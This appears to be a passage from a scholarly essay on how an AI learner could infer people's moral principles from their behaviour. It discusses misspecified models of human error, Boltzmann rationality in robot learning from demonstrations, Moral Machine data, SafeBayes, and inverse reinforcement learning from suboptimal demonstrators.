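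Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that Baron and Goodwin had misunderstood parts of the model, made some arguments that conflicted with the evidence, and confused a pattern in people's answers with the mental processes that explain it. In the model, a preference for inaction is a pattern that appears whatever the rules and consequences, and why people have it is a separate question. This answers the first objection if the aim is only to describe people's answers, but a learner meant to infer their moral theory must still determine whether reluctance to act is part of it. Baron and Goodwin (2021) defended their criticisms.

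A more technical objection concerns the model's assumption that a person's *C*, *N* and *I* are the same in all four versions of a dilemma. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2023), in *Invariance Violations and the CNI Model of Moral Judgments*, tested this assumption by letting participants skip questions, and found that it failed in two experiments. The comparison between Ann and Ben still shows that forbidden actions alone cannot separate rules from reluctance, but the exact values researchers have estimated deserve less trust.

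### Errors that average out and errors that lean

Some errors in moral behaviour look random. Hausladen and colleagues cite an estimate that people in public-goods games initially make random decisions 18.5% of the time, and less often with experience. If someone meant always to keep her promises but decided by coin toss 18.5% of the time, she would still keep about 91% of them. A learner that expected some noise would easily infer that she meant to keep them all.

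Even random errors can be biased in one direction when people choose an amount. A free rider who means to contribute none of her 20 tokens can only err by contributing something. If she picks an amount at random 18.5% of the time, she will contribute about 1.9 tokens on average and seem slightly generous. Someone who means to contribute everything will average about 18.2 and seem slightly selfish. If a learner uses only the averages, random error makes extreme moral views look more moderate.

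Most of the other errors lean in a direction that depends on where the learner gets its evidence.

| Source of error | How it changes the evidence | Wrong theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest and weakness of will | People do less than they think they must | Morality demands little |
| Aiming to be as good as one's peers | Groups share the same shortfall | The local custom is all that anyone owes |
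| Concern for reputation | People do more when others can see | We owe a great deal to strangers |
| Reciprocity | People give more to those who give to them | We should care about everyone, or especially about our friends |
| Imagining a sacrifice instead of making it | People promise more than they give | Morality demands a great deal |
| Imagining a harm instead of causing it | More people refuse to harm one to spare several | We must never cause harm, whatever the benefit |
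| Reluctance to act | People refuse whether or not a rule applies | Causing harm is much worse than allowing it |

Baron and Goodwin think reluctance to act may be part of people's morality. If it is, the last row is not a mistake. Habit is missing from the table because it can bias behaviour in either direction. It preserves whatever someone used to do, so it biases her behaviour towards the morality of her upbringing or of an earlier period in her life.

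Errors in opposite directions may cancel, but only by luck. Suppose that, in an office with an honesty box for coffee, employees who think they must pay do so 30% of the time when alone and 80% of the time with a colleague present. Those who think payment is optional pay 10% of the time when alone and 60% with a colleague present. A learner is built to assume that the first group pays 90% of the time and the second 10%, wherever they are, so it classes anyone who pays more than half the time as believing in a duty to pay. It will class nobody as believing in that duty if it observes people only when they are alone, and everybody if it observes them only in company. It classes both groups correctly only if a colleague is present on between 40% and 80% of the occasions it observes.

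## Whether a learner can detect and correct a wrong model of people

The learner at the honesty box assumed that people pay at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching, and it had no way to detect that they don't. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't expose the error, because the rule only compares hypotheses with one another. But a learner can check how surprising the record would be if the hypothesis it rates most probable were true.

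The first learner to watch the woman who gives three times in ten considered only two hypotheses, that she gives 90% of the time or that she gives 10% of the time, and it came to favour the second ("optional"). If she really gave 10% of the time, her chance of giving at least three times in ten would be about 7%, which is unremarkable, but her chance of giving at least thirty times in a hundred would be about one in forty million. After she has given thirty times in a hundred, the learner's odds for "optional" are 10<sup>38</sup> to 1, even though the same data are overwhelming evidence that both hypotheses are wrong.

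This check needs hypotheses that can fail. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the maximum causal entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability. One sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every situation, so their smoothed maximum is always log 1 = 0. The future is therefore worth the same whatever the person does, and the model exactly reproduces the policy it started from. For the woman who gives three times in ten, the reward is −1.20 for giving and −0.36 for refusing. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, and they would fit equally well if she had chosen at random with the same probabilities.

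### When a person looks irrational on every hypothesis

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot a way to notice that it was missing a hypothesis. People guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a cup. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It assumed that people were Boltzmann-rational, but inferred β together with the weights θ:

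$$P(\theta, \beta \mid \text{movement}) \propto P(\text{movement} \mid \theta, \beta)\,P(\theta, \beta).$$

A high β means that the person's movement fits the aims in θ well, and a low β means that it looks almost random. If β is low for every θ, the robot takes this as a sign that the person wants something it has not considered. Every θ must have the same overall size, because doubling its weights has the same effect on predicted behaviour as doubling β.

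The same idea can keep a moral learner from mistaking noise for principles. Suppose a woman chooses a hundred times between helping two people, with the same difference in need each time, and helps the needier one 52 times. A learner with β fixed at 1 reaches odds of *e*<sup>52−48</sup>, or about 55 to 1, that she favours the needier person rather than the less needy one. Another learner starts with even odds between a β of 1 and a β of 0.1. After the same choices, it finds the lower value about 39,000 times as probable, and its odds that she favours the needier person are only 1.5 to 1, which reflects how little her choices reveal about her principles.

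Twelve people gave demonstrations to a robot arm. When they kept the arm away from a laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations made the robot confident of the right aim. When they kept it away from their own bodies, an aim that was not among the robot's hypotheses, the robot assigned low values of β to every hypothesis. In a later study, twelve participants pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. A robot that learned less from corrections its hypotheses could not explain ended up closer to the intended behaviour when the right aim was missing from those hypotheses, and did no worse when it was included.

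The method failed when the same behaviour fit both a missing aim and a listed one. In another trial, participants started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. From these paths, the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. Similarly, if a woman helps only members of her church, and most of her neighbours belong to it, she will seem to care about neighbours. Bobu and colleagues think that only varied evidence can expose such errors, and that a learner with more hypotheses needs more of it.

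β can also be low when the robot's model includes the person's aim. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's measure favoured bringing it down near the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked erratic, though all twelve together revealed the aim. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing aim from a mistake in the Boltzmann model.

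For a moral learner, then, a misfit could come from a missing principle or from a human failing. The woman who helps the needier person 52 times in a hundred may be following some other principle, or choosing without thinking. Suppose the learner adds the principle "helps whoever asked first", and this accounts for 95 of the hundred choices. The misfit is gone, but she may believe that those who ask first have a stronger claim, or she may help them to avoid having to compare their needs.

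More recent work has the robot ask about features its teachers neglected. People teaching a robot cannot attend to everything at once, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts the features of a task into those that people handled consistently, those that matter but that people handled inconsistently, and those that are irrelevant. It then asks people to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected features, and explains which features to concentrate on. In simulations with few questions, using this diagnosis beat a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the diagnosis and the explanations each improved the robot's inferences.

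A moral learner could do something similar. If a woman's giving varied erratically with distance, the learner could ask her to compare two people who differ only in how far away they live. But her giving may be erratic because she overlooks distance even though she cares about it, or because she doesn't think it matters. Merker and colleagues separate these cases by using a language model to estimate, from a description of the task, which features are irrelevant. That is reasonable when the question is whether an apple near the robot's path matters. But if the learner used a language model to decide whether distance is morally relevant, the answer would be a normative assumption, and the learner would use it to interpret her inconsistency.

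### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for missing principles in a much larger record of 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine website. In each decision, a user chose which of two groups of pedestrians an empty self-driving car would hit. Their starting theory gave each kind of pedestrian a value, added up the values on each side, and included penalties for the car swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally.

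The obvious way to improve a theory is to study its worst predictions, but in a very large collection of dilemmas these are often flukes. If *y* is what people chose, *f* their true tendency and *g* the theory's prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2,$$

where σ² is the noise in people's answers, which no theory can remove. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions, without any moral theory, and compared the theory with the network instead of with the raw answers. With enough data, the network comes closer to *f* than the answers do, so a large gap between its prediction and the theory's suggests that the theory has missed something predictable.

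The theory's prediction was furthest from the raw answers in a dilemma where the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% chose to kill the people, compared with only 11 to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The theory had predicted 12% for this dilemma and the network 17%, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the result as noise.

The theory and the network differed most on dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one, the theory predicted that 70% of respondents would let the car hit the person, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The theory's two penalties had together outweighed the greater value it gave to a human life. Agrawal and colleagues added a missing principle, that humans come before animals, which helped to correct the error. They repeated the process four times.

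| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the pedestrians only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Starting theory with the principles added in four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the usual answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last figure is a ceiling, calculated from the same answers it predicts. The gain over the starting theory was only 1.2 points, but the comparison also uncovered patterns that Agrawal and colleagues confirmed in experiments with about 2,000 new participants. When the choice was between a human and a dog, people saved a criminal 11 to 28% less often than they saved other humans. They tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. When no signal showed who was crossing legally, they treated a man or a large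 person in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete some benefit of the doubt.

The rule about children resembles a principle of criminal law, which requires that an offender knew the act was wrong. The treatment of criminals is harder to classify. Agrawal and colleagues think people denied criminals a protection they gave to other humans, but someone who believes in retribution might defend that. They suggest the third pattern may come from motivated reasoning, in which people who already wanted to save the woman found a reason to blame the man. The network can learn all three patterns equally well, because judgments that follow a bias shared by millions of people are as predictable as judgments that follow a principle.

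The improved theory includes a preference for saving fit people over fat ones among its "deontological principles", alongside the rule against swerving. This is harmless in a model meant to predict judgements, but a learner that treated the model as people's moral theory would conclude that they think athletes have a stronger right to live. Another fifteen million decisions would only make the learner more confident in that conclusion.

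Some normative assumptions are easy to supply because people agree on them. In the theory, a girl had to count for as much on the left of the screen as on the right, while the network could value her differently on each side. If people had favoured one side, nobody would have called that preference a moral principle. People don't agree in the same way on how much a criminal should count.

### When Bayesian learning does not settle on the best hypothesis

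Berk's theorem suggests that a learner that cannot correct its model may still settle on the best hypothesis it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a learner can fail to do this in an ordinary statistical problem.

Grünwald and van Ommen's learner predicted one number from a weighted sum of up to 50 others. It assumed that every observation was equally noisy, but half of the observations were exactly zero and the rest were twice as noisy as the average. The best hypothesis used only four of the 50 predictors and had exactly the right formula, and the prior gave it a fair chance. Yet the learner came to favour complicated formulas full of irrelevant predictors, and over the first hundred observations its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but it took longer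 with 100 predictors to choose from, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with an unlimited number it would never recover. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that a learner can fail to recover in a more artificial problem.

The failure arises because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and an average of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. If a woman gives half the time, an even mixture of "she gives 20% of the time" and "she gives 80% of the time" predicts the correct probability, though both hypotheses are wrong. In the experiment, the mixture's success was also a sign that the learner's assumptions were wrong. After about 90 observations, it had outperformed the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring if those assumptions were true.

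Even a learner with only those two hypotheses can become far too confident. Grünwald and van Ommen use two hypotheses like these to show that the odds swing back and forth as the record grows. If the learner expects people who think aid is required to give 80% of the time and people who think it optional to give 20% of the time, each gift multiplies the odds for "required" by 4 and each refusal divides them by 4. From even odds, 53 gifts in a hundred chances bring the odds to 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 to 1 for "required", while 47 gifts bring them to 4,096 to 1 for "optional". A woman who gives half the time has a better than 60% chance of producing odds at least this extreme one way or the other, so two learners who watched her in different years could easily become almost certain of opposite theories.

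Grünwald and van Ommen's repair gives the data less weight:

$$P(H \mid \text{data}) \propto P(H)\,P(\text{data} \mid H)^{\eta}.$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the example above, an η of 0.1 would reduce odds of 4,096 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, tries several values and scores each by how well single hypotheses drawn from the learner's beliefs would have predicted each new observation. Because hypotheses are scored singly, a mix of bad ones can't score well just because their errors offset one another. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods did not work. Compared with Bayes' rule, SafeBayes did about as well when the learner's model was right and far better when it was wrong.

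But this repair can only help the learner find the best predictor, and the best predictor may have the wrong values. When the woman gives 30% of the time, the first learner's odds for "optional" after *n* occasions become

$$9^{\,0.4\,n\,\eta}.$$

With η = 0.1, ten occasions produce odds of only 2.4 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1, but after a hundred occasions the odds reach 6,561 to 1. The learner makes the same mistake but takes ten times as long, and with any positive η it would still come to favour the same wrong hypothesis. SafeBayes would be unlikely to lower η here anyway, because it does so when the learner's beliefs stay spread over hypotheses that predict differently, and this learner quickly settles on one.

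Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the hypothesis closest to the truth in Berk's sense is often of no interest in itself, but in their experiments it had the right formula, so it was worth finding. Horter and colleagues' method could reverse a conclusion because it treated some judgements as less reliable than others, but the biased judgements had to be identified first.

### Varied settings and outside measures of belief

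New kinds of evidence can help the learner detect a wrong model of people more than a longer record of the same kind. For example, the learner at the honesty box could detect its mistake by comparing days when employees are alone with days when a colleague is present. Experimenters who study moral behaviour already make similar comparisons, routinely varying how much people give up to help, who receives the help and who is watching.

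But the comparison would not show which setting reveals people's morality. Employees may give in to temptation when alone and break a rule they accept, or they may pay for something they consider optional because they would be ashamed not to in front of others. Psychologists can measure how much an audience changes behaviour, but to say which behaviour expresses someone's principles, they would also need a view about the conditions in which people act on their principles, such as privacy, calm or having time to think.

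A learner could also measure people's beliefs separately. Economists' dynamic discrete choice models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, assume that people choose whatever maximises their expected reward, given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. This assumption lets economists predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and changed the tax very little, so economists can learn little from its history about what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars, and predicted that lowering this tax and raising the fuel tax would make most Danes better off, increase revenue and reduce pollution.

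The values inferred this way will be wrong if the model is wrong about what people believe, as they were for the woman who refused to give because she thought charities waste the money. But a learner could ask her what share of a gift she thinks reaches people in need, and perhaps pay her for an accurate estimate.

This remedy carries over to morality better than most, because what happens to a donation is a question of fact. But people sometimes believe what suits them. If she thinks charities are wasteful because this excuses her from giving, a learner that takes her belief as given will infer that she is acting on her principles, when the belief may be her way of avoiding them. Even someone who knew how she came to hold the belief would have to decide whether to treat it as an honest mistake or a moral failing.

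### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe several people, none of whom need be optimal. Instead of the usual kind of behavioural model, they require an upper limit ε for each person on how far she falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds her limit.

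For example, let *v*, between −1 and 1, be how much better it is to give than to refuse. A woman who gives three times in ten falls short of the best choice by an average of 0.7*v* if giving is better, and by 0.3 times the size of *v* if refusing is better. If her limit is an average shortfall of 0.2, *v* must be between −0.67 and 0.29. If another woman gives nine times in ten and her limit is 0.05, *v* must be between −0.06 and 0.5. Both limits hold only if *v* is between −0.06 and 0.29.

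Each new person observed can only shrink the range of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that this range can narrow to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody observed comes near that behaviour. The proof assumes that the people observed cover enough cases and that the limits on their shortfalls are close to the actual shortfalls. They also constructed cases in which their method succeeds, while a maximum-entropy learner and one that ranks the demonstrators keep a fixed error. Their experiments in small grid worlds and in training language models agreed with the theory.

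The method works only if the limits do not exclude the true rewards. If *v* were really 0.5, the first woman would fall short by 0.35, so her limit of 0.2 would exclude the true value, and no later demonstrator could restore it. Looser limits are less likely to exclude the true value, but they leave a wider range of possible values. A *v* of zero satisfies even the strictest limits, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues add further conditions to exclude such rewards.

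A moral learner could easily find demonstrators who differ in how well they live up to their principles, but it would be hard to set a limit on how far each one falls short. A driving examiner can do this roughly for a learner driver because the examiner already knows what good driving is. To say how far the first woman falls short morally, someone would have to know how much giving matters, which is what the learner is trying to find out. She could set her own limit, but people who expect a lot of themselves might report large shortfalls, and complacent people small ones. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same true rewards, so a learner could pool only people who hold the same morality, and would have to identify them before it knew what that morality was.

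### Limiting what a morality can contain

The remaining remedy is to restrict the hypotheses. This makes errors easier to notice, since behaviour may fit none of the theories on a short list, while a long list would contain an explanation for anything. But the true theory is also more likely to be missing from a short list. Moral philosophers already propose restrictions, for example that a principle may not mention particular people by name. That would exclude a theory on which only Ann has to keep her promises, but it would not settle most serious disagreements.

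Economists use a stronger restriction when they fix the reward of one action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to fixing other quantities, such as the average reward of the available actions, and notes that researchers usually use their knowledge of the subject to choose what to fix. The choice matters only if the environment changes, for example because a helper changes it.

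Suppose a woman on her daily walk sometimes comes across a child struggling in a pond, and pulls the child out 88% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that a rescue is worth 2 more to her than walking on. If nothing she does affects how often children fall in, her conduct reveals only this difference, not the value of either act. A learner that set the reward for doing nothing at zero would conclude that each rescue is worth 2, and a helper relying on it would lead her to as many drowning children as it could find. If the learner instead set the reward for a rescue at zero, walking on would be worth −2, and the helper would keep her away from the pond, provided that an ordinary walk also counted as zero.

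The rescuer would presumably much prefer that no child fell in, and values of −98 for rescuing the child and −100 for walking on would fit her behaviour equally well. An economist studying a firm can often find out what it costs to leave a machine alone, but whether leaving a child in the water is morally neutral depends on the moral theory the learner is trying to identify.
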